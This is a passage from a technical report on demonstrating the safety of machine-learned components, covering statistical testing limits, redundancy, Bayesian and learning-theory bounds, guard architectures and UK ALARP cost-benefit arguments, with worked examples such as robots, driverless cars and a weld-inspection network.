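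The result depends on the channels failing independently, and the proposed check for this is a statistical test. If two channels each miss 1 obstacle in 500 and are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in 250,000 cases. If the second channel also misses one in ten of the obstacles that the first misses, both fail once in 5,000 cases, fifty times as often. The monitor term in the stop-sign formula avoids this assumption because the developers measure the catch rate on the recogniser's actual failures. But they need enough failures to measure it, and at the railway target they would find hardly any.

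#### Separate rates for separate conditions

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) replaces the single miss rate with a separate rate for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night. The method starts with wide uncertainty about every rate and narrows it as evidence arrives from tests or from components running in the background of real vehicles. If it is unclear which conditions applied to an observation, the method divides that observation between the possibilities. It weights the rates by how often each combination occurs to get an overall rate that can be compared with t.

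They tried this on a detector trained on American street scenes. It found 16,101 of 24,650 labelled people, or 65%, far below the 99.8% in the stop-sign example, though the tasks differ. It did almost the same in clear daylight as on average, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22 people. Those 22 people barely affect the average, and a standard bound on the pooled results would still be very narrow.

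Developers can use the separate rates to decide where to improve the model, where to collect more data and which conditions to exclude from the scope. But each rate needs its own evidence. To show a miss rate below 0.002 at 99.99% confidence in fog alone, the developers would need about 4,600 foggy cases with no misses. The method also depends on identifying the conditions correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some of the clear-day results to fog at dawn, the detector appeared to perform better in fog than it did. Even a small number of misplaced results had a visible effect because there were so few foggy cases.

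## When the calculated number can be believed

The makers of the stop-sign recogniser had to show a failure probability below 1 in 500. The factory robot needs one below 1 in 100,000, and the freight trains' obstacle detector must give fewer than one false report of a clear track per 10 million hours. Developers can use the same statistical methods in all three cases, but a smaller limit requires more test data. Errors in the assumptions that hardly matter when the limit is 1 in 500 can also be as large as the limit itself when it is 1 in 100,000.

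### How much testing a small number needs

If a component fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Developers who want 95% confidence must run enough trials to bring this probability down to 5%. For small p, they need about

n ≈ ln(20) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

trials, all without a failure. For the robot, that means 300,000 encounters without a misread gesture. A robot that meets 10 people an hour would take 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years of round-the-clock work, and ten robots would take about four months. A single misreading would raise the requirement to about 470,000 encounters. At the 99.99% confidence that the Fraunhofer group suggested for the robot, the makers would need about 920,000 encounters with no misreading.

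Testing a system to show that it fails no more than once in a billion hours requires 3 billion failure-free hours, which is more than 340,000 years for a single machine. Aircraft designers work to this limit for catastrophic failures. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that nobody should expect such a failure during the entire service life of all aircraft of one type, which may be a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. They also argue more simply that if all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours is only about even. To reach those odds for a billion hours, engineers would have to test one copy for about 115,000 years, or 1,000 copies for more than a century.

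Two papers established this limit for ordinary software in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini argued that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate what they called ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about software on which lives depend, and added that running several versions of a program side by side would not solve this, because nobody could show that the versions failed independently.

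Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, its makers would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take about 5 billion miles if deaths occurred at about the expected rate.

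Waymo's safety research covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Even if nobody had died, that distance would show with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below one per 19 million miles, and that upper limit is almost five times the human rate. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the same distance was enough to reveal a large reduction in injury crashes.

The public may also want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be "a disaster", although about 3,200 people die on German roads each year. Bloomfield and Rushby think it plausible that the target could be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Showing that driverless cars were 100 times better would require 27.5 billion miles without a death.

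### Assumptions that fail for learned components

These figures assume a perfect test. Bloomfield and Rushby think even a limit of 1 in 1,000 is demanding, because the testers must draw cases at random from real use, reproduce the real conditions and judge every output correctly. Learned components make all three tasks harder.

| Assumption | How its failure shows | Effect on the calculated probability |
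|---|---|---|
| The test cases represent real use | Conditions logged in operation have different frequencies from those in the test | Too low if the test has too few hard cases, too high if it has too many |
| The trials are independent | Failures come in runs, or error rates differ between sites by more than chance would explain | Right on average, but the upper bound is too low |
| The test data are new to the developers | The error rate rises on freshly collected data | Too low |
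| The labels are correct | Labellers disagree, or a second search finds missed objects | Usually too low, but too high where the component is right and the label wrong |
| The component and its surroundings stay the same | Inputs, warnings or error rates drift | Out of date, and too low if conditions have become harder |

Developers can correct for an unrepresentative test if they know how it differs from real use. Suppose the robot misreads 1 encounter in 200,000 in bright light and 1 in 20,000 in dim light. A test with equal numbers of each would give an error rate of 1 in 36,000. In a factory where 95% of encounters are in bright light, the true rate is 1 in 138,000, and the robot meets its limit. On a night shift with 90% in dim light, it is 1 in 22,000. But developers cannot reweight a condition they never recorded. If 1 encounter in 50,000 is of a kind missing from the test, and the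 robot always misreads that kind, its error rate is at least twice the limit however well it does in the test.

Images are not independent when a camera records the same scene repeatedly. Suppose the 100,000 stop-sign images show only 5,000 signs, with 20 images of each. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per sign and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same sign. If ρ is 0.5, the 100,000 images are equivalent to about 9,500 independent ones. In a test of about that size, the recogniser would be allowed to miss only 0.05% of the signs, instead of 0.15%.

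An error rate per image can also leave out the failure that matters. Before an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, its sensors had detected her for more than five seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unspecified object, a bicycle and an unknown object, and so never predicted where she was going. The developers of such a system should calculate the error rate per whole encounter rather than per image.

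If trials may be related, a long run without failures can reduce the confidence that a system deserves. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, modelled a safety monitor whose chance of error depends on its previous result. They calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor's stated beliefs could justify in an error rate below 1 in 100. If the assessor had any doubt that the trials were independent, this confidence first rose with each success and later fell towards zero. An unreliable monitor can have a perfect record if it spends the whole test in easy conditions, and this explanation becomes relatively more likely when the record is extremely long. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, had already found cases in which a system that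 never failed deserved less confidence than one that failed a few times.

Reusing test data lowers the apparent error rate, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a team tests twenty versions of a sign recogniser on the same 10,000 images and keeps the best. If every version really misses 1 sign in 500 and their errors are unrelated, each should miss about 20, but the best will typically miss only about 12. The team would then report an error rate about 40% too low. The error rate can also look too low when images of the same junction appear in both the training and test data. Developers can reduce this effect by splitting the data by place and date.

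Label errors had a large effect on the stop-sign calculation, and data from operation may not include the correct labels. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows a car's next move or intervenes. If it allows the move, later sensor data show whether that was safe. If it brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, and the developers have to simulate it. With the robot, errors are hard to detect when it drives on. If it has misread a gesture, the person usually steps aside, so the log shows an uneventful encounter. If the makers counted only collisions, they would miss 99 of every 100 misreadings.

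Some changes to a system's surroundings are deliberate. For example, researchers have made small stickers that cause image classifiers to misread traffic signs. The failure probability depends on how often each input arrives, so an attacker who chooses the input can make a very rare failure happen at will. A claim to meet a numerical target therefore has to exclude attacks or deal with them separately. Changes to the component matter too, because *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested.

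### Testing around each example

Some researchers try to learn more from each labelled image. A classifier may recognise one picture and fail on an almost identical one, and an ordinary test would reveal this only if it happened to include both. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide all possible inputs into small cells and test many slight variations within each. The failure probability is then

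λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input in real use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. Engineers call the distribution of inputs in real use the operational profile. The cells must be small enough for all the inputs in one cell to have the same correct answer.

Dong and colleagues first tried this on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. They estimated a failure probability of 0.49%, although the classifier misclassified 1.8% of its test points. On two other sets of points, they estimated 0.83% when the test error was 8%, and 0.52% when the test error was 0.79%.

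Dong and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the classifiers' robustness to small changes, but the method may also miss errors. Many cells contain no labelled example, and for these they take the classifier's own most common answer as correct. If the classifier is consistently wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts almost no errors there. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions, and a safety case has to find those regions.

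The statistical bound is also doubtful. For the first set of points, the paper gives an upper bound of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate, but its formula gives about 0.88% with the variance it reports. The published bound would be right only if the figure labelled as a variance were a standard deviation.

Images have far too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to between 8 and 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test a random sample of cells. Their bound for images accounts for the randomness of sampling cells but treats the profile and the error rate within each cell as known. They applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a real wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs. Training the wheeled robot's detector to resist small disturbances reduced its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81,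 and Dong and colleagues warn that such a trade-off may make a component less reliable overall.

The method is most useful for this comparison, because an ordinary test could miss fragile behaviour and a robustness test could miss poor accuracy. It does not yet give a trustworthy upper bound for a safety case. Dong and colleagues themselves say that the unsolved problems include learning the operational profile from sparse data and finding the correct answer for unlabelled inputs.

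### Starting from prior confidence

The rule of 3 ÷ p leaves out everything developers know about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But if the test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone could justify a complete distribution.

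With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what there is evidence for, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its engineering goal. The calculation then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε and wants to show that it is at most p, a less demanding limit. After n miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence is at least

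θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, all the doubt sits just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one.

Zhao and colleagues use this to revisit the RAND figure of 275 million miles. If the assessor is 90% confident in advance that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is only 10% confident in advance, the car needs 476 million miles without a death.

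The required mileage is lower almost entirely because of the prior. The first assessor was already 90% confident before the car had driven a mile, and 69 million miles added only five percentage points. Failures also increase the required mileage much more under this method. With 43 deaths, showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take 79 billion miles instead of 5 billion.

The same method shows how far evidence from one place can support a safety claim in another. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles in one city and its makers want to move it to a second. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The 170 million is more than the first city required because the assessor has no direct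 evidence that the car meets its goal in the second city.

An assessor can also be too optimistic without knowing it. Salako and Muhammad consider a log that records each failure of a monitor but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. The missing detail makes no difference until the first failure. In one of their examples, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who treats all failures alike needs about 10 billion more correct decisions to regain the lost confidence, while one who separates the two types may need 10 trillion. If good monitors might never make one type of error, a single error of that type suggests that this monitor is not a good one, and later successes may never restore the assessor's confidence.

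The lesson also applies to logs of fewer than 10 trillion decisions, which is more than anyone will collect. The target claim covers only safety-related failures, so the log has to show which failures are safety-related. If it does not, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible mix of failure types and using the worst result.

Conservative Bayesian inference is mathematically sound, but its usefulness depends on where the prior confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A learned component rarely has comparable evidence of its own, so the method is more useful for a car with such a subsystem than for the learned component alone.

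### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory can bound a model's error rate from its training data alone. A model that makes no errors on n training examples is probably good, unless the developers chose from so many possible models that one was likely to fit by luck. If training could have produced any of M models, then with confidence 1 − δ the true error rate of such a model is at most

(ln M + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n

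A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has M = 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 22 million. To show an error rate below 1 in 500, the developers would need about 11 billion training images without an error. With a separate test set, they would need only about 4,600 images without an error for 99.99% confidence.

Researchers can tighten such bounds by showing that a trained network can be compressed into a much shorter description. With 100,000 images, though, the description would have to fit into about 275 bits, or roughly 34 characters of text. The training images must also be independent and representative, so this method doesn't avoid the problems that affect tests. A separate test set is much better for a safety case.

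### Multiplying the failure rates of redundant channels

Engineers can also combine several mediocre detectors. In the freight-train design, each of three modules contains two channels, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel overlooks 4 obstacles in 100, and that both channels in a module overlook the same one with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. If an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day, the rate of dangerous failures is

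(2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

which is about 300 times better than the limit of 10⁻⁷. (For a single module, the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The final result does not depend on this figure.)

The calculation describes a design whose performance nobody has measured. The 4% error rate is an assumption, and the researchers propose tests of independence but report no results. They would identify the pixels that determined each channel's answer and check whether the two sets were statistically related. But two channels could use different parts of an image and still both overlook an obstacle because it is the same colour as the track bed.

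Even slight dependence between the channels would invalidate the result. If all six channels overlook the same 1 obstacle in 10,000, the rate of dangerous failures is at least 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than eighty times the limit. To show that the system meets the limit without assuming independence, the developers would have to test the complete system on about 2.5 million obstacles without a failure. A train that met two obstacles a day would take about 3,400 years to meet that many. Gleirscher and colleagues also point out that the European railway standard accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults, so it would not support this argument for a neural network.

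Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can show such independence, because some situations are hard for every detector. In one San Francisco accident, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian beneath a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the victim along the road. Test sets are unlikely to have included people being thrown under the wheels, and several differently trained detectors might all have failed. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse detectors are generally more reliable than one and that engineers can justify modest confidence in their independence, but the train calculation requires far more confidence than that.

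### Assurance around the component

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a safety case should rely on learned components as little as possible. Engineers can justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours for an aircraft because they understand its design well enough to believe that few or no faults remain, which leaves them much less to prove by testing. If they are 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without a failure justify expecting about 10n more failure-free hours, instead of n. Ten thousand hours of testing without a failure might then be enough to justify the first 100,000 hours of service, and experience from that service would support the next stage.

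Nobody understands a trained network in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. For systems built on machine learning, they see particular difficulty in specifying how the system works and in verifying that it meets its safety requirements. They also warn against concentrating on the component. They attribute accidents of modern aircraft to faulty requirements, and none to failures in verification. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. A component can meet its numerical target and still cause an accident if the target is set for the wrong failures.

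One proposal is to surround the learned component with guards, simpler parts that check its behaviour and intervene, instead of trying to prove that the component itself is reliable. For example, a drone flown by a neural network can carry a conventional navigation system that turns it back at the edge of its permitted airspace. The safety argument then depends on the navigation system, which engineers know how to verify.

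Many guards, however, need to perceive the world. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to detect them, and the best way to do that is usually another learned component. Simple emergency braking does not need one, but it reacts late and does not prevent every kind of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several layers, in which diverse learned components handle most dangers smoothly and a conventional backup intervenes rarely. The safety argument would rely mostly on the backup.

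They say that the method of Dong and colleagues meets many of their requirements and is reasonable for someone who wants to show that the component itself is trustworthy, but they would prefer checks during operation to statistical modelling. Dong and colleagues could reply that some functions have no conventional guard, so someone must either estimate the component's reliability or give up the application. Even where a guard exists, its designers have to know how often the component will fail, because a backup that brakes sharply every few minutes would be unacceptable and perhaps dangerous.

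Both approaches therefore need a number for the learned component. With a good guard, that number can be much less strict, so Bloomfield and Rushby have the stronger case wherever a conventional guard is possible.

### How small a number developers can defend

The table gives the number of error-free trials for each limit and a judgement of what developers can defend for a learned component by itself.

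| Limit per use | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99.99% confidence | Can developers defend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 920 | Yes, with a representative sample |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,200 | Yes, if they also measure label errors and use outside the scope |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 92,000 | Sometimes, with a narrow scope and carefully checked labels |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 920,000 | Rarely, because small errors in the assumptions exceed the limit |
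| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 9.2 million | Not from tests of the component alone |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 9.2 billion | No |

In the middle of this range, wrong labels and encounters outside the scope are a bigger obstacle than the number of trials. A fleet of robots or cars can collect 300,000 encounters fairly quickly. But at a limit of 1 in 100,000, the developers must also show that fewer than 1 encounter in 100,000 has a wrong label that hides a failure, and that even fewer fall outside the scope. In the stop-sign example, the allowance for label errors alone was 1 in 1,000.

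The robot's makers would therefore struggle to defend their limit of 1 misreading in 100,000 encounters, but they can change the design so that they don't need it. The limit assumes that 1 misreading in 100 ends in a collision. Suppose they add a conventional proximity sensor that stops the robot in time to prevent 99 of every 100 of these collisions. Only 1 misreading in 10,000 then ends in a collision, so the gesture component may misread 1 encounter in 1,000. To show that it meets this limit with 95% confidence, the makers need 3,000 error-free encounters instead of 300,000. They must also stage enough misreadings to show that the sensor works in the conditions where the component fails, but they can do that in a test hall.

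## Showing that no further reduction is reasonably practicable

With a proximity sensor, the factory robot could meet its collision limit even if its gesture component misread 1 encounter in 1,000, which would support the target claim. To support the practicability claim, the duty-holder must also show that it has taken every further safety measure except those whose cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

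### Drawing up the list of measures

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) gives a procedure for situations where good practice may not be enough. The duty-holder reviews how accidents could happen and what already prevents them, then identifies the relevant good practice and follows it as far as it applies. It then identifies further measures that would reduce the risk and takes those that are reasonably practicable.

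ONR expects the list of options to begin with the safest and to include partial measures and combinations. It prefers eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and prefers either to controlling it. Among controls, it prefers engineered protection to procedures that people have to remember.

The safest option for the robot is probably to do without the learned component, and Adler and Klaes advise developers to start with that option. Factories already use driverless vehicles whose safety does not depend on machine learning. A robot that stopped whenever anyone came near would not need to read gestures, though it would work more slowly. The next options are lower speeds and separate walkways, then the proximity sensor, then improvements to the component itself, such as more training images of workers in gloves. The last option is training the workers to keep out of the way. A developer who started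 from the existing design might list only the improvements to the component.

Some measures also create risks. ONR gives the example of a safety device that activates when it should not. A robot that brakes suddenly could drop its load on someone.

The duty-holder must then give a reason for each measure it rejects. *How can health care organisations make and justify decisions about risk reduction?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital team that identified 99 risks to kidney patients having surgery. The team worked on the six highest-ranking risks, choosing that number based on its time, resources and what it could control. It had no guidance on whether it could leave the other 93 alone. Health care has no equivalent of the ALARP framework, but in industries such as nuclear power and petrochemicals, the safety case records these decisions and the regulator can challenge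 them.

No law requires a separate ALARP document, according to ONR, but a court would ask for evidence. A useful entry for a rejected measure would state its expected benefit and cost, along with the source and date of both estimates. The date is especially important for machine learning, because a measure that was too expensive two years ago may be cheap now.

### What counts as good practice for machine learning

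If established good practice fits the situation well, the duty-holder may need no further argument. ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice come first, followed by regulators' guidance, other written guidance such as international standards, and established but unwritten industry practice.

Most existing guidance for learned components is in the lower part of this ranking. It includes York's AMLAS method and recent international documents such as ISO/IEC TR 5469, which ONR covers in a report on AI.

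Good practice often develops from accidents. After several fatal incidents with tower cranes, HSE studied the mechanical failures and worked with the industry to agree on better practice, which led to a revised British Standard. Engineers have had much less time to learn from accidents involving machine-learned components.

HSE recognises something as good practice only if it can be specified clearly, including when it applies. "Keep the test data separate from the training data" would probably qualify, because it is precise and well established. "Use sufficiently diverse training data" would not, because two competent developers could disagree about whether a dataset was diverse enough.

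ONR distinguishes good practice from best practice, which it regards as more than the law requires, so a developer does not have to adopt every new technique that does well on a benchmark. But HSE warns that good practice changes as technology improves and controls become cheaper, and in machine learning both can happen within the life of one product. The Fraunhofer group gave such changes as a reason not to write a fixed list of measures for learned components, because the claim that the list reduces risk as far as is practicable could soon become invalid.

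The nuclear industry has a related problem with novel designs. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) reports complaints that it is hard to know when "enough evidence is enough". It encourages regulators and companies to be open to emerging good practice, and to accept judgement and rough estimates where detailed analysis would be out of proportion to the risk. These principles apply only to the nuclear industry and add no new duties, but they would suit a low-risk learned component. For high-consequence systems, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure, so a low calculated error rate would not make up for a lack of good practice.

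The robot's brakes, emergency stop and conventional sensors must still meet the usual standards, so its developers need to argue from first principles only about the gesture component and how the rest of the robot responds to that component's errors.

### Comparing costs with benefits

For measures beyond good practice, the duty-holder can estimate costs and benefits in money. HSE accepts such an analysis as part of an ALARP argument, but not as the whole of it, and does not let duty-holders use it to undermine existing standards or good practice. ONR adds that the analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering, and that most ALARP arguments do not need one.

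The calculation itself is simple. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's own checklist that an association of pipeline operators published, allows a duty-holder to reject a measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The disproportion factor is the ratio of cost to benefit above which the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to set it, and HSE has no formula. The usual rules of thumb come from John Locke, a former head of HSE, at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, about 2 if the risk was low and about 10 if it was high.

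ONR repeated these figures in October 2025, but HSE (2025) is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors and has moved the old versions to the National Archives. A developer would therefore do better to present the factors as a long-standing convention than as a fixed rule.

The UKOPA checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values of £1.25 million for a death, £140,000 for a serious injury and £11,000 for a slight one, eliminating the risk would be worth £8,200. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £82,000.

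The duty-holder may count the cost of installing and running a measure, training people to use it, and any production lost as a result. It may not count the cost of an unnecessarily luxurious version of the measure, or costs that fall on other people. Any money the measure saves reduces its cost. The benefits must cover every kind of accident and illness the measure would prevent, not just the one that prompted it.

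Duty-holders may also discount future costs by 3.5% a year and future safety benefits by 1.5%. Over ten years, £1 a year therefore counts as about £8.30 if it is a cost and £9.20 if it is a safety benefit. This difference slightly favours measures with continuing costs, such as retraining a model every year.

#### An example with 500 robots

Suppose a company runs 500 of the robots in its own factories, each for 4,000 hours a year. At the limit of one collision per million hours, it should expect 2 collisions a year, or 20 over ten years. If each causes a serious injury, the total harm comes to £2.8 million at the 2003 value. The table compares three possible measures, using invented costs and no discounting.

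| Measure | Cost | Benefit without the sensor | Ratio of cost to benefit | Benefit once the sensor is fitted | Ratio of cost to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity sensor that prevents 99% of collisions | £1 million | £2.77 million | 0.4 | – | – |
| Extra training images that remove a third of misreadings | £60,000 | £933,000 | 0.06 | £9,300 | 6.4 |
| No gesture component, so robots stop for everyone | £15 million | £2.8 million | 5.4 | £28,000 | 536 |

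The company should clearly fit the sensor. Once it has, the extra training images prevent much less harm, and their ratio of 6.4 is above the usual maximum of 3 for workers, so it might seem that the company could refuse to collect them.

The checklist advises against this conclusion when the inputs are uncertain. Estimates in such an analysis can be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the company has used the most cautious value, a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that is not a compelling reason to reject a measure. Here the ratio of 6.4 is about twice the disproportion factor of 3, which is within the margin of error. If one collision in ten killed someone, the ratio would fall to 3.6. The company would have to improve its estimates or collect the images, and collecting them might be cheaper.

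By the same reasoning, the company could convincingly reject the option of doing without the gesture component only if it had the sensor. With the sensor, the ratio is 536, which is far too high for plausible errors to change the conclusion. The sensor therefore helps to justify using a learned component at all.

The result also depends on who is making the argument. The £15 million is the cost of slower work, which this company bears because it operates the robots. A manufacturer that sold the robots to other companies could count the cost to its own business as a sacrifice, but not its customers' lost time.

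### Stopping when improvement levels off

The example assumes that the company knows how many misreadings the extra images would remove. Developers of learned components seldom know this in advance. They could instead follow the Fraunhofer group's proposal and stop each measure when its gains level off. They would set the stopping rule for each measure by comparing its cost with its benefit.

If the developers keep the results of each attempt, an assessor can see that they did not stop after the first acceptable one. But if the results level off, that doesn't by itself prove gross disproportion, which also depends on how much harm the next small improvement would prevent.

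Let c be the cost of another round of improvement and F the disproportion factor. The duty-holder may stop when

c > F · Δp · n · h · v

where Δp is the expected fall in the failure probability, n is the number of times the component will be used, h is the share of failures that cause harm and v is the money value of that harm. A levelling curve shows only that Δp has become small.

If another week of tuning removed 1% of the gesture component's misreadings, the improvement would be almost invisible on a graph, but in the fleet of 500 robots without the sensor it would prevent 0.2 collisions over ten years, a benefit of £28,000. With a factor of 3, the company would have to do the work unless it cost more than £84,000. The owner of a single robot would have to spend at most £168. The curve is equally flat in both cases, so a rule based only on the curve would end the tuning too early for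 the fleet or too late for the single robot.

Curves can also appear flat because there are too few analysis data to reveal an improvement. A recogniser that misses 1 stop sign in 500 will miss about 20 in a set of 10,000, but chance will typically change that count by 4 or 5. If the developers cut the miss rate by a tenth, the recogniser would miss about two fewer signs, a difference they could easily overlook. Running both versions on the same images would help, because the developers could examine the signs on which the two versions disagree.

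The developers may also have exhausted one measure but not the others. A search for better training settings may stop producing gains because the training data contain almost no images taken in dim light. Adding such images, or using a new kind of model, could start the curve falling again. ONR asks what more the duty-holder could do, and that includes all of these options.

Levelling off is therefore good evidence about the measure the developers have tried. To use it to argue gross disproportion, they also have to show that their data could have revealed a worthwhile improvement, estimate the benefit of the next round across all the systems in use, and explain why they did not try a different measure.

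### The value of testing a weld inspector

Developers can apply the same reasoning to testing, which costs money and may not change what they do. In 2025 a group that included a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute worked through an example for a neural network that inspects welds. The network sorts X-ray images into four categories: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (gas bubbles in the metal) and lack of penetration (weld metal that does not fill the full depth of the joint).

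The group tested the network on 246 images and used the results to estimate how often it would confuse each category with the others. The group then compared manual inspection, full automation and a hybrid in which a person checks some of the network's answers. Expected costs include inspection, repairs and the consequences of mistakes.

| True state of the weld | Manual inspection | Fully automated | Hybrid |
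|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Manual inspection costs £350 per weld, and the rest of the manual figure is the cost of repair. The network is much cheaper for sound welds, but for defective ones the expected cost of its mistakes outweighs the saving, so the best choice depends on the proportion of welds that are defective. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

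For welds that lack penetration, the hybrid costs £323 more than full automation, about the price of a manual inspection. This suggests that the person mostly rechecks welds the network has flagged. Such checks prevent unnecessary repairs but do not catch defects the network has missed.

The group also used explanation techniques to look for faults in the network. It took a radiograph that the network had correctly classified as showing lack of penetration and adjusted the image until the network classified the weld as sound. Some of the necessary changes were in the dark region where metal was missing, which is some evidence that the network used the defect itself to classify the image. If the changes had all been elsewhere, the group would have had a reason to investigate further.

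#### How much more testing is worth

To decide whether to test the network further, the group calculated the value of information, which is how much better a decision someone could make by knowing more. In simplified form, the value of knowing the network's error rates perfectly is

minₘ E[C(m)] − E[minₘ C(m)]

where C(m) is the cost of inspection strategy m and E is an average over the error rates that the network might have. The first term is the cost of choosing the best strategy now. The second is the average cost of choosing after learning the true error rates.

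For 100 welds that lack penetration, the difference is £5,107. No test gives perfect knowledge, so this is the most that further testing could be worth. The group says the risk from the network is ALARP once further verification would cost more than the benefit it would bring.

A test has value in this calculation only if its result could change a decision. Although the network was imperfect, the group did not expect further testing to change the best strategy for sound welds, so it expected no benefit from that testing. Developers could use this principle to avoid spending heavily on tests that would not change what they built or how they used it.

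### How far the weld example supports an ALARP claim

The calculation minimises expected cost, so £1 of harm counts the same as £1 of inspection. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with a disproportion factor of 1. The group writes that further reduction should be "disproportionate", but the British test requires it to be grossly disproportionate.

A higher factor would make a large difference. In the example, about £1,500 of the £4,502 for automated inspection comes from the chance that the network misses a lack of penetration altogether. If this is the only defect that occurs, full automation is cheaper than manual inspection when more than 82% of welds are sound. Multiplying the £1,500 by 3 raises that threshold to 94%, and multiplying it by 10 raises it to 98%. These thresholds assume that the whole cost of a missed defect is harm to people. If part of it is lost production, the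 factor applies only to the rest, and the threshold rises less.

The 2011 judgment that Nail quotes criticised the gross disproportion test and would support a test closer to the group's. If the law moved in that direction, a factor of 1 would be easier to defend.

#### The chance of a missed defect

The network correctly classified all 60 test images of welds that lacked penetration, so the £1,500 does not come from any observed mistake. The group combined this result with a prior distribution equivalent to adding one imaginary image to each of the four categories. One of the resulting 64 images is a defective weld that the network calls sound, so the estimated chance of a miss is 1 in 64. The £1,500 therefore implies a cost of roughly £100,000 per miss.

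The group uses a probability distribution because a single estimate does not give enough information to evaluate risk. This is reasonable, because a simple count would put the chance of a miss at zero. The prior is not especially pessimistic, since 60 correct answers show with 95% confidence only that the network misses fewer than about 1 such weld in 20.

But the decision depends on the choice of prior. If the network missed fewer than about 1 in 270, it would be cheaper than manual inspection even for these welds. A network that misses 1 in 64 has a 39% chance of classifying all 60 images correctly, and one that misses 1 in 270 has an 80% chance, so passing the test does little to distinguish them. The developers would need about 800 such images without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 270. A safety case that used this method should show how the result changes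 with other plausible priors, as HSE's advice on sensitivity analysis would require.

#### Inspectors who make no mistakes

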